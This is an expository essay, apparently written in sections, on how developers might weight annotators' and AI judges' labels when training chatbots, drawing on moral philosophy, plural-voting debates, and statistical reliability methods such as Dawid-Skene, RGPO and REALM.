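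A person on dialysis knows what the day after a session is like, and how Answer A would sound to someone who is frightened. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and can't fully write down. *Rethinking Moral Expertise* (Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, 2014) puts tacit knowledge at the centre of its account of expertise. But the people who have this experience and can still label answers are a skewed sample, because many of those who refused dialysis, or tried it and stopped, have died. Their relatives can fill part of the gap, but they know the situation from the daughter's side.

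| Part of the question | Whose judgement should count for more |
| --- | --- |
| Survival, symptoms and options | Kidney specialists |
| Whether an answer follows an agreed guideline | Careful, consistent annotators |
| Whether its reasoning holds together | People skilled in moral argument |
| How it would come across, and what it omits about daily life | Patients and relatives |
| How hard a chatbot may press such patients to accept treatment | A representative panel with equal votes |
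| Whether this man has dialysis | The man himself |

Giving panel members equal votes on how hard to press patients is the controversial choice. If skill in moral reasoning makes people more likely to be right about such questions, the panel should arguably give its best moral reasoners more say.

### Can anyone be a moral expert?

For part of the twentieth century, leading British philosophers denied that their subject qualified them to tell anyone how to live. Peter Singer discusses two of them in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (2015). A. J. Ayer held that moral judgements express attitudes and so cannot be true or false. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong.

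Singer had challenged both in a short article, *Moral Experts* (1972). He argued that no society's moral code is perfect and undisputed, so a good person sometimes has to work out what to do. For example, someone overpaid by a rich person may be torn between admitting it and sending the extra to famine relief. Wanting to do right is necessary but doesn't supply the answer. Finding it takes relevant facts, a grasp of moral concepts, some way of combining the two, and watching for one's own bias, such as a liking for meat when the question is whether to eat it. Someone who knows the arguments and has time to think should therefore reach a well-founded conclusion more often than someone who doesn't.

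Singer's argument is persuasive, but it supports giving philosophers' judgments more weight less strongly than it seems to. A developer can give any annotator the facts about dialysis and an hour to think, which provides half of the advantage Singer describes. The claim that philosophers are less biased is also doubtful, since experiments by social psychologists suggest they are about as prone to bias as other people.

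That leaves skill with concepts and arguments, which Singer's later lecture illustrates. He writes that much of his work consists of showing that common beliefs don't fit together. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but they don't condemn someone who fails to save a child in a poor country at a similar cost. Singer grants that people still have to decide which belief to give up, since they could restore consistency by deciding that it is fine to leave the child in the pond. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, similarly expects philosophers to help people make more informed choices while still disagreeing about how much each consideration should weigh.

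If so, a philosopher would probably help most by presenting arguments to the panel before it votes. Giving the philosopher's label extra weight would help less, because a label omits the argument behind the verdict.

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training contributes to it. Philosophers have a stake in this question, and they disagreed about what the expertise consists of. An essay from Oxford University Press (2016) quotes the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks that people with very strong views on abortion or euthanasia are making a mistake if they have never studied the underlying theory. He advises them to be more sceptical of their own beliefs, which does not require adopting his. Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should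 not be moral experts*, rejects some of the usual arguments against moral expertise, including that philosophers disagree too much. He objects instead that moral theories are built on common-sense morality, which philosophers share with everyone else.

Even if moral experts exist, there may be something wrong with deferring to them. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) says it is fine to take a friend's word that animals can suffer, but odd to take the friend's word that eating them is wrong and act on it without being given reasons. She explains the oddity through what she calls moral understanding. To understand why something is wrong, a person must be able to follow and give the explanation, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. Being told the answer doesn't give someone these abilities. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone said it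 was right has done the right thing, but Hills thinks the act lacks moral worth.

She accepts that deferring is sometimes the better option. In one of her examples, which comes from the philosopher Karen Jones, Peter sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising all but the crudest cases. Jones thinks that when women he knows call a man sexist, Peter should believe them even if he can't see why. The women have experience of sexism, but the example doesn't mention any training in ethics.

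Hills is writing about people, and a reward model's scores don't need to have moral worth. Her account still bears on training, because a click is almost exactly the kind of testimony she worries about, a verdict without reasons. A model trained on an ethicist's clicks may reproduce the ethicist's judgements about dialysis but get ventilators wrong, as might a person who had memorised the answers. Written reasons would give the developer a better chance of checking whether the judgement carries over to new cases. The same concern applies to what the chatbot tells the patient, since Answer A gives him a conclusion and Answer B gives him material for reaching his own.

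### Extra votes for the educated

Political philosophers have long debated whether better judges should have more power over shared decisions. John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that everyone should have a vote but that educated people should have several. He wrote that when two people who share a business disagree, one has to give way, and it is better for the person with worse judgement to do so. In politics nobody has to give way entirely, because each opinion can be "counted at a certain figure", and Mill wanted to give more weight to the opinions of better-qualified voters.

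Mill attached conditions to it:

- Wealth should not earn extra votes, except as a temporary makeshift. Education should, and where no one can test it directly, occupation can stand in for it.
- Anyone, however poor, must be able to earn the extra votes by passing an open examination.
- People must be able to understand the grounds for the extra votes and see that they are fair.
- The educated must never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else.
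- In a matter that concerns one person alone, that person's opinion prevails, however much wiser someone else may be.

The man's own decision about dialysis falls under the last condition. The chatbot's policy towards all such patients is a joint concern, so Mill would allow some people's votes to count for more there. On a panel of 50 specialists and 950 other people, five votes per specialist would give the specialists 21% of the total. Mill's limit on the power of the educated would rule out 19 or more votes per specialist, because the specialists would then have at least half.

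David Estlund gives the best-known modern reply in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003). *Estlund on Epistocracy* notes that many democrats reject epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, by denying that political questions have true answers or that only a few people know them. According to the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Estlund instead accepts that there are correct answers and that some citizens are better at finding them, but denies that this justifies giving those citizens power over others. He calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy and responds, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In an essay for Cato Unbound (2006), he compares it to arguing that if Catholics are right about what the law should be, they are entitled to rule.

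Estlund argues that expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to all reasonable points of view, including mistaken ones. Under this test, we can disregard people who object because they want to be king, but not people who merely doubt that the supposed experts are wiser.

He then argues that extra votes for the educated fail this test, even if everyone agrees that education improves judgement, because the educated may also differ from the rest of the population in ways that make their judgement worse. For example, the people who seek education might be more racist than average and remain so afterwards, which could cancel what they gained. A defender of Mill can correct for known imbalances by giving the extra votes to a subset of the educated with the right mix of race, class, gender and religion. But some biases are practically impossible to measure, and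 others have not occurred to anyone. Estlund imagines that the highly educated turn out to be more sexually frustrated and to make puritanical laws. He thinks the justification fails even if nobody can prove that such a bias exists, because suspecting one is not unreasonable given the history of literacy tests in the American South.

Even if a developer balanced a panel of kidney specialists by sex, race and income, a patient could reasonably suspect that people with medical training tend to favour treatment. First-hand experience is open to similar doubt. Estlund considers the claim that victims of injustice know best what justice requires, and replies that the same suffering may have damaged their judgement in other respects. This is compatible with what Jones says about Peter, because Peter knows that he is bad at spotting sexism and can choose to trust the women, whereas a developer who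 gives some people's judgements more weight imposes that trust on others who may have good reason to withhold it.

In a passage quoted by Econlib (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan accepts that a nutritionist may not force a diet on anyone, however good the advice. He argues instead that incompetence is a reason to deny people power over others. In a comment on the same page, he adds that this principle doesn't itself give power to experts. Other commenters objected that someone still has to decide who is incompetent, which is itself a form of power. In training, the distinction between denying power to some people and giving it to others almost disappears, because excluding a contributor means setting their weight to zero, which raises everyone else's share.

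Another reply is that Estlund's test is too strict, since people could reasonably doubt the wisdom of almost any arrangement. Estlund partly agrees. He says equal votes can't be defended as wiser either, and would have to rest on something like fairness. He would also let legislators and judges have more power than ordinary citizens. By the same reasoning, a specialist panel with extra power over a chatbot's medical answers might be acceptable if it got that power through a procedure people could accept. Coyne requires something similar of annotators who act as authorities.

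Estlund's fallacy also applies less strongly to a company than to a state, because a chatbot doesn't make laws and its users can leave. The suspicion of hidden bias is harder to dismiss, because it concerns whether the weighted labels are any better. Developers can check for bias on medical facts by comparing specialists' answers with known outcomes, but they have no such check when the question is how hard to press a frightened man.

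### Judging values instead of people

If ranking people is the difficulty, a developer could ask people to rank values. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, call their version moral graph elicitation. It produces a map of which values people consider wiser than which others, and in what context. They tried it on 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. It works as follows:

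1. Each participant picks a difficult request to a chatbot. There were three, including one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do.
2. GPT-4 interviews the participant about what the chatbot should consider, and asks about choices the participant has made. It sums up the answer on a "values card", a list of what a person with that value pays attention to. Slogans such as "abortion is murder" don't count, so the interviewer asks what lies behind them.
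3. Software merges cards that express the same value.
4. GPT-4 writes short stories in which someone moves from one value to another. Participants judge whether the person became wiser. If most of them agree, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one.
5. An algorithm ranks the values in each context.

The ranking uses PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages. A value scores highly if arrows point to it from values that themselves score highly:

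score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × (sum, over values u with an arrow to v, of score(u)/number of arrows leaving u),

where N is the number of values and d is usually 0.85. Suppose participants judge that A is wiser than B, and that D is wiser than A. Counting arrows gives A and D one each. PageRank, after rescaling so that the scores sum to one, gives D 47%, A 34% and B 18%, because D also benefits from the judgement that A improves on B. People who never compared B with D have still helped D.

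The trial took a typical participant 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. After seeing where their own value had ended up, 89% of participants thought its position was fair.

Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether expertise rises in the rankings without anyone naming experts. They looked for participants who had told the interviewer that they had had or considered an abortion, and found 60 such conversations, which yielded 20 different values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in about 13 of the conversations (22%). As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value climbed towards the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

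This is an attractive answer to Estlund because everyone has an equal vote on the values, so nobody has to accept that women who have faced the decision are wiser in general. It also partly addresses Hills's concern about deferring without reasons, since each story gives a reason for the change.

The evidence is thin, though, because it concerns one value in one scenario, and most participants with relevant experience expressed other values. "Informed Autonomy" may also have risen because it appeals to Americans generally. When participants chose among cards, they endorsed those from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and those from other scenarios 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalise, but it could equally mean that the cards are too general to include what someone learns from facing an abortion.

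A larger problem is that GPT-4 conducted the interviews and wrote both the cards and the stories, with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they haven't measured by how much. A disagreement can also be lost in the interview, as one published transcript shows. A Christian participant said that the chatbot should help only Christian users follow their religion, because encouraging another faith would violate the participant's own. The interviewer replied that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, although the purpose of the exercise was to find values for a model that everyone would use. The card was entered under the title "Religious Adherence", without the restriction.

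The trial covered only the United States, and the researchers had not yet trained a model on the results. They expect that some conflicts, especially power struggles, have no wiser value that both sides would accept. For those conflicts, they suggest separate models for different groups or an ordinary vote.

### How far specialists agree

Giving specialists extra weight makes more sense if they agree with each other. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested that agreement on business decisions. In the study, 47 professionals in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on real cases. For each question, two specialists independently graded answers from six AI models. They scored each answer on a five-part rubric, marked which points it covered on a checklist written by the question's author, and ranked all six answers by preference. The grading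 took more than 4,000 hours.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. If there are no ties, two rankings order a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs the same way.

| Who is compared | Preference | Rubric | Checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two specialists | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| AI judge and one specialist | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
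| AI judge and the specialists' average | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Six answers make 15 pairs. Two specialists ranked about ten of those pairs the same way, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance. The AI judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, agreed with a specialist on about eleven.

Arnal and colleagues warn against concluding that the AI judge represents specialists better than a specialist does. They call its higher agreement an artefact of the judge exaggerating differences between models. On the rubric, it gave the best model 4.54 out of 5 where people gave 4.14, and the worst 2.72 where people gave 3.04. But exaggeration alone can't explain the result, because τ depends only on the order of the scores, and stretching them doesn't change that order. A more likely explanation is that each specialist's ranking combines a view that specialists share with a large personal component. If the personal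 component behaves like random bell-curve noise, a judge that reported the shared view perfectly would reach a τ of only about 0.5 with any one specialist's preferences, close to the AI judge's 0.47.

How well an AI judge that follows the specialists' shared view can substitute for them depends on why they differ. If they differ because of fatigue or carelessness, nothing is lost. But if one specialist cares more about employees and another about speed, the AI judge removes a disagreement about values. Arnal and colleagues believe AI judges do miss valuable diversity of this kind, although they tested only one judge.

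Specialists can have real expertise even when they agree only weakly. For 33 questions, the researchers included an answer written by the question's author without telling the graders. The graders preferred it to every model's answer 74% of the time. The questions favoured people somewhat, because authors had to rewrite each one until an AI model covered no more than 60% of the checklist. Still, specialists who often disagreed about the AI answers could usually recognise a colleague's answer as better.

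The specialists also agreed more about specifics than about overall quality. The correlation between two specialists' scores was 0.52 for the checklist and 0.29 for the rubric. This is a reason to ask a kidney specialist whether an answer mentions that the man could try dialysis and stop, as well as which answer is better. A checklist doesn't remove the disagreement entirely, because one specialist decided what belongs on it.

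EuroExec had no lay graders, so it can't show whether specialists agree with each other more than other people do. Its figures may not apply to medicine either. Kidney specialists can check their survival estimates against patient records, so they may agree on those estimates far more closely than managers agree on strategy. But there are no records that would help them agree on how firmly to urge a reluctant patient.

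## Estimating each contributor's expertise from data

A developer who wants to give a kidney specialist's survival estimates more weight can first compare them with patient records. Most labels can't be checked against records, so the developer has to infer reliability from how often contributors agree with each other. This can mislead badly, because copies of one AI model usually agree even when they are wrong, and a person with unusual values often disagrees with the other contributors without being less reliable.

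### Gold questions

Developers usually mix gold questions, whose answers they already trust, with ordinary ones so that workers can't tell them apart, according to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021). They can also use gold questions as an entrance test, or to train workers by giving them feedback.

The log-odds rule turns a score into a weight. An annotator who gets 17 of 20 gold questions right has a measured accuracy of 85% and a weight of 1.73, but luck strongly affects a score based on so few questions.

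| Score | Plausible true accuracy (95% interval) | Plausible weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 of 20 | 64% to 95% | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 170 of 200 | 79% to 89% | 1.3 to 2.1 |

Short tests sort annotators badly. With a pass mark of 17 out of 20, about 23% of annotators whose true accuracy is 75% will pass, and about 35% of those whose true accuracy is 85% will fail.

A common way to avoid infinite weights for perfect scores is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to everyone's score. The weight for 20 out of 20 is then 3.0, and the weight for 17 out of 20 falls to 1.5. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) also penalises workers whose reliability is uncertain. In its simulations, with 31 workers and ten gold questions, selecting workers with this penalty gave slightly better results than without it.

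*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb from research on numerical estimates that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker supplies. A worker who supplies 400 labels would get 20 gold questions, and one who supplies 10,000 would get 100. For preference labels, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends between a few tens and a hundred. An AI judge can answer thousands at almost no cost, so the number is limited only by the supply of trusted answers.

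*How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) notes that developers usually write those answers by hand, and proposes starting with a small set and enlarging it by combining several workers' answers to new questions. This is cheaper, but scoring workers against the enlarged set measures their agreement with the crowd. If most workers share a mistake, it enters the answer key, and workers who answer correctly lose points. Paying experts to check the answers avoids this.

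*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* sets two conditions for a good test of annotators. The answers must be certain, and the questions must have the same format and come from the same mix as the rest of the work. These conditions conflict when the work includes questions of value, such as how bluntly to criticise a business plan. Such questions have no certain answers, so the test has to leave them out and no longer matches the work. A high score then shows that an annotator reads carefully and knows the facts, but it is no reason to give more weight to that annotator's judgments about bluntness.

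### Cooke's method for scoring experts

A simple count of right answers doesn't measure how sure the contributor was. Risk analysts often use a method, set out by the mathematician Roger Cooke in 1991, that also scores experts on their uncertainty. Experts answer numerical test questions from their own field whose answers are known to the analyst but not to them. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the true answer should fall below 5% of the time, a middle value that it should fall below half the time, and a high value that it should exceed 5% of the time. A kidney specialist asked for the median survival time of a group of patients might give a middle value of 16 months, a low value of 9 and a high value of 30.

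Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance. With N questions, the analyst calculates

2N × (sum over the four ranges of s × log(s/p)),

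where s is the fraction of true answers that fell in a range and p is the fraction that should have. The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds this number. Then

weight = calibration score × information score,

or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, since an expert could otherwise look well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ones.

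Overconfidence sharply lowers an expert's calibration score. Counts of exactly 1, 9, 9 and 1 give a score of 1, counts of 3, 7, 8 and 2 give 0.27, and counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 give about 0.0001. The expert with the last set of counts, whose ranges missed the truth 10 times out of 20, would probably have no influence.

A developer could do something similar with labels by asking for a probability with each choice, then checking whether the labels given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. But Cooke's method, like gold questions, needs true answers, so a specialist's score on survival estimates doesn't measure their judgment about how hard a chatbot should press someone to accept dialysis.

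### Estimating reliability without known answers

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate reliability from the labels alone. Their model assumes that every item has one true label, and that annotators make mistakes independently once that label is fixed. The calculation starts from a guess, usually the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

1. Using the current estimate of each annotator's accuracy, calculate the probability of each possible true label for each item.
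2. Using those probabilities, re-estimate each annotator's accuracy.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Statisticians call this kind of procedure expectation-maximisation, or EM.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each choose between two answers on 100 items. They all agree on 65. Ana is the odd one out on 5, Ben on 10 and Cleo on 20. Assume each answer is equally likely to be right.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
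| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the majority | 95.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| After one round | 95.1% | 88.8% | 77.6% |
| Final estimate | 96.8% | 87.4% | 76.7% |

At the start, the method estimates a 35% chance that Ana's answer is right when she disagrees with the other two. By the end, the estimate is 57%, so the method chooses her answer over the majority's, even though it was given no correct answers.

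The full model allows for different kinds of mistakes. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry C(t, k) is the probability that the annotator gives label k when the true label is t. The two steps become

probability of true label t ∝ (how common t is) × (product over annotators of C(t, label given)),

C(t, k) = (sum of the probabilities of t over the items the annotator labelled k) / (sum of the probabilities of t over all the items the annotator labelled).

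An annotator who tends to avoid hard choices, for example, will have high entries in the column for ties.

### From confusion matrices to loss weights

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) brings this method into the training of language models. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, start from comparisons that several people have labelled. Each label is a vote for answer A, a vote for answer B or a tie. RGPO works as follows:

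1. Estimate a three-by-three confusion matrix for every annotator with the two alternating steps.
2. Take the most probable true label for each comparison, and drop the comparison if that label is a tie.
3. Give each annotator a reliability score q, the average of the three entries in the matrix where the label given matches the true one.
4. For each remaining comparison, calculate the share of reliability on each side, ignoring tie votes. If the shares are P and 1 − P, the consistency is s = 1 + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P), which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split.
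5. Multiply the comparison's training loss by ½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ is a setting that is normally 1.

With equally reliable annotators, this gives the following weights:

| Vote | Loss weight |
| --- | --- |
| 5 to 0 | 0.88 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.64 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.51 |

A unanimous comparison therefore counts only about 1.7 times as much as a narrow one. The fourth step also weights annotators in proportion to q, so someone who picks among the three labels at random, with a q of one third, still has more than a third of the influence of an annotator with a q of 0.9.

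Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two public datasets with two small open models. When Llama-3-8B was trained with DPO on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, RGPO raised its win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%. In the same test, the win rate of the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Qwen2.5-7B gained most with SimPO, a method related to DPO. Its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 69.1% to 85.4%, or from 73.1% to 80.1% after adjusting for length. AI judges decide the winners on both benchmarks.

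Most of the benefit seems to come from dropping and relabelling comparisons, and less from the loss weights. In the Llama test, the first two steps alone reached 45.4%, while the loss weights without the reliability estimates reached 42.5%, below plain DPO. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under a simple average of the votes. A much cruder filter, which removed labels that annotators had marked as guesses or unsure, reached 45.2%.

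The other dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't record who gave which label. Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator, and RGPO still raised most scores. They see this as a sign that the positions carry useful information about quality. It could also mean that discarding contested comparisons helps even when the reliability scores don't correspond to individual annotators.

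Comparisons that lose weight are often matters of taste. In one MultiPref example, all four annotators preferred the same explanation of a Sierpinski triangle, a geometric pattern. In another, four annotators split evenly between two lists of ways to keep food warm. Huang and colleagues say the preference they infer isn't meant to be a single objectively correct answer, but their calculation still counts every departure from it as unreliability.

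### REALM and its limits

Dawid-Skene needs several labels per item, which many developers can't afford. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability during training instead, with one expertise value β for each annotator. They treat each label as a mixture of the language model's own prediction and a random guess among K options:

probability of the label = β × (model's probability for it) + (1 − β)/K.

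Training adjusts the model and every β together. An annotator gets a high β if their labels fit what the model is learning from everyone, and a β close to zero if their labels look random. If there are four options and the model gives an annotator's label a 1% chance, the label has about 26% of its usual effect on the model when β is 0.9, and less than half a percent when β is 0.1. REALM therefore discounts surprising labels even from annotators with a high β, which helps when the label was a mistake but hurts training when the model was wrong.

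A model trained with REALM to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, using one real crowd label per comment, was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training on the same labels and 96.3% for training on the true labels. The researchers chose the 150 annotators who agreed most with the true labels and the 150 who agreed least, so annotator quality varied unusually widely. REALM made almost no difference on a dataset of emotions in Reddit comments labeled by trained raters of similar quality.

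REALM's estimates of expertise are much less accurate when there are only two options, which is the usual format for preference labels. In a simulation with two-option questions, it gave an annotator who was right 90% of the time a β of only 0.28, which corresponds to an accuracy of 64%. A developer therefore couldn't read β as a measure of accuracy, although the trained model still did much better than one trained without REALM because the other annotators' values fell to zero. REALM also needs a fixed list of possible labels, and it gives each annotator the same value on every question within a task. The largest model tested had 780 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

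Ghiasvand and colleagues also found that training on Dawid-Skene's labels can produce a model that does worse than guessing. In one simulation with four-option questions, one annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. A model trained on Dawid-Skene's labels scored 19.4%, while ordinary training on all the labels scored 44.9% and REALM scored 56.6%. The unreliable majority had biased Dawid-Skene's estimates of the true labels towards its own mistakes.

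### Three identical judges against two people

Copies of a fairly good AI judge can do the same thing. Suppose three AI judges are copies of one model, always give the same answer, and are right 70% of the time. Two people are each right 85% of the time and make mistakes independently. The AI judges hold three of the five votes, so the majority answer is always theirs.

Measured against that majority, the AI judges are right 100% of the time. A person matches it when both are right or both are wrong:

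0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 64%.

The next round can't correct this, because an estimated accuracy of 100% gives the AI judges infinite weight, so their answers remain the labels. The final labels are right 70% of the time. If the developer followed the two people when they agreed and the AI judges when they didn't, the labels would be right 90% of the time.

More data increases the method's confidence in the wrong estimates. The method assumes that judges make mistakes independently, and under that assumption three judges could agree on every item only if they never made a mistake. The wrong estimates therefore make the votes on a typical item about 2.8 times as probable as the true accuracies do, and this factor compounds with each additional item.

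One remedy is for the developer to add items with trusted answers and measure accuracy on those items alone. Pooling them with the other items hardly helps. If 100 trusted items join 10,000 others, the AI judges get 70 of the trusted ones right and still appear to be right on all the rest, so their estimated accuracy is 99.7%. Using only the trusted items gives each AI judge a weight of 0.85 and each person 1.73, so two people who agree outvote three copies. Five copies would still outvote the two people, because accurate weights don't correct for double counting.

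Another remedy is to give each model family one vote. In this example it works perfectly. With two options, sources that make independent mistakes satisfy

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. The two people agree with each other on 74.5% of items, so (2p − 1)² = 0.49 and each person is right 85% of the time. They agree with the AI vote on 64% of items, which puts the AI at 70%.

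Real model families aren't independent. At the average correlation Kohli measured, a panel of seven would be worth only about two independent votes. Dawid-Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panel and an independent one, even when given the correct answers.

A developer can also model the dependence directly by allowing for errors that judges share. Kohli cites CARE, a 2025 method of this kind that reduced errors in combined labels by up to 25%. But a developer can't always tell from votes alone which sources share errors. Suppose the AI judges were right 85% of the time, and the people were right only 70% of the time and tended to make the same mistakes as one another, with a correlation of 0.39. Every combination of votes would appear exactly as often as in the original example. No method could tell the two situations apart without some trusted answers,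 however many unlabelled items it used.

A modest number of trusted items is usually enough to tell whether the people or the AI are the better judges. If the people are better, one of them will outscore the AI on about 83% of 20-item tests and about 95% of 50-item tests.

### Choices that follow an underlying reward

The methods so far give an annotator the same chance of a mistake on easy and hard comparisons. Another approach assumes that mistakes are more common when two answers are close. Liu and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a parameter β for each annotator:

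P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))).

Here β measures how closely a person's choices follow the underlying reward r, unlike the β in REALM. At β = 0 the choices are random, and at β = 1 they follow the ordinary model. When two answers differ by one point of reward, someone with β = 3 chooses as if they differed by three, and so picks the better one 95% of the time.

A person's β can also vary by topic. A pharmacist, for example, may judge doses very reliably but poems no better than anyone else. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, made β depend on the question in simulations with four artificial teachers, each with a different speciality. Sending each question to the most expert teacher gave a simulated walking robot an average score of 890, compared with 259 when teachers were chosen at random. The selection used the true values of β, which a developer can't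 observe in real people.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated β by giving people a known goal and observing how well their choices served it. For a chatbot, this might mean asking annotators to pick the better answer for a user who wants brevity above all, so that the right answer doesn't depend on the annotators' own preferences. In the researchers' study of seven people, using fitted values of β improved learning from demonstrations, which participants found hard to give, but made little difference for simple comparisons, which they found easy.

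Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone mistakenly prefers an answer that is one point worse. With β set to 1, this mistake has a 27% chance, so it changes the estimated reward only a little. With β set to 5, it has a 0.7% chance, so it counts as near proof that the worse answer is better. A developer who isn't sure how reliable someone is should therefore guess low.

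An annotator who sometimes makes mistakes can be more useful than one who never does. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone who never makes a mistake will always prefer A to B, whether A is slightly better or far better. Someone who sometimes confuses answers of similar value will prefer A 60% of the time when it is slightly better and 99% of the time when it is far better, which reveals the size of the gap. Under the formula above, a label is most informative about the size of a gap when the annotator picks the better answer about 92% of the time, which for a one-point gap means a β of 2.4. An annotator with a β of 10 would provide about a hundredth as much information about that gap.

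Barnett and colleagues tested this on simulated restaurant recommendations with 21 teachers. Their method chose reliable teachers first, to find out which features people liked, and less reliable ones later, to find out how much they liked them. It learned faster than a method that always asked the most reliable teacher. The result assumes that every teacher's β is known, that all the teachers want the same thing, and that their mistakes depend on the gap in value between the options. If a bored annotator clicks at random one time in ten, a developer can't learn the size of the gap from the resulting mistakes. A developer can also ask people how strongly they prefer an answer.

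### When a low score marks a minority value

Dawid-Skene, RGPO, REALM and the basic β model all assume one true label or one shared reward, so someone who sincerely disagrees with most people on a contested question gets a low score. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) objects that estimating reliability by EM treats differing perspectives as invalid.

A single score can also give a dissenter too little weight on factual questions. Suppose half the items are factual and half are contested, and an annotator gets 95% of the factual items right but sides with the majority on 20% of the contested ones. Her overall agreement is 57.5%, which gives her a weight of 0.30, about a tenth of the 2.94 she would get based on her accuracy on factual items alone.

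Developers need to know why an annotator disagrees. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates error, where the annotator didn't follow the instructions, from ambiguity, where the instructions don't settle the case, and subjectivity, where the label depends on personal values or beliefs. It recommends retraining or removing annotators who make errors, and writing better instructions for ambiguity and subjectivity. Better instructions settle ambiguous cases. When the disagreement is about values, they can make labels more consistent, but only because whoever writes them has decided the question for the annotators.

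Annotators' reasons can help to identify the cause of a disagreement. In HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, annotators labeled each post as hateful, offensive or neither, and highlighted the words that led them to their label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined pairs of annotators who disagreed on whether a post was hateful or offensive. In 58% of the pairs, more than half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. Most of these people had evidently read the post the same way but drawn the line between hateful and offensive in different places. They may have disagreed about how bad the words were, or only about what the labels meant.

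Sometimes a minority of annotators is right about a fact that the others miss. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) gives the example of coded insults that only members of the targeted group recognise. A majority vote would mark annotators from that group as wrong on the posts they understand best.

Consistency is an imperfect test of whether an annotator is trying. People who hold a minority value tend to repeat their answers and careless annotators often don't, but some spammers, who answer without making a real effort, are perfectly consistent. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) compared three common reliability scores on two datasets where other checks had already identified the spammers. In one, 123 people rated the safety of AI conversations, and in the other, 207 crowd workers gave opinions about their work. Most spammers' answers were statistically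 similar to everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer to everything, whereas the scores mostly work by finding people far from the average.

As a result, the scores often removed sincere dissenters and kept spammers. In the survey of crowd workers, no score classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators, because when more were removed, every method they tested moved the average label away from the genuine annotators' views. If a reliability score is only good enough to remove the worst few percent, it is too crude to set weights for everyone else on contested questions.

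*NUTMEG* (2025) takes a better approach, estimating carelessness while allowing groups to have different true answers. In simulations, its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the real values. It recovered most of the minority's true labels, though less accurately than the majority's. As the share of spam rose from 0% to 25%, accuracy for the minority fell by about 4%. When an item has only two or three minority annotators, one careless label can look like a difference of opinion or hide a real one.

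*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests giving higher quality scores to annotators who belong to minority groups or are more sensitive to offensive language. This could help catch the coded insults. But a developer who raises these annotators' scores without evidence that they are more accurate is deciding whose objections should count for more and recording that decision as a measurement of quality.

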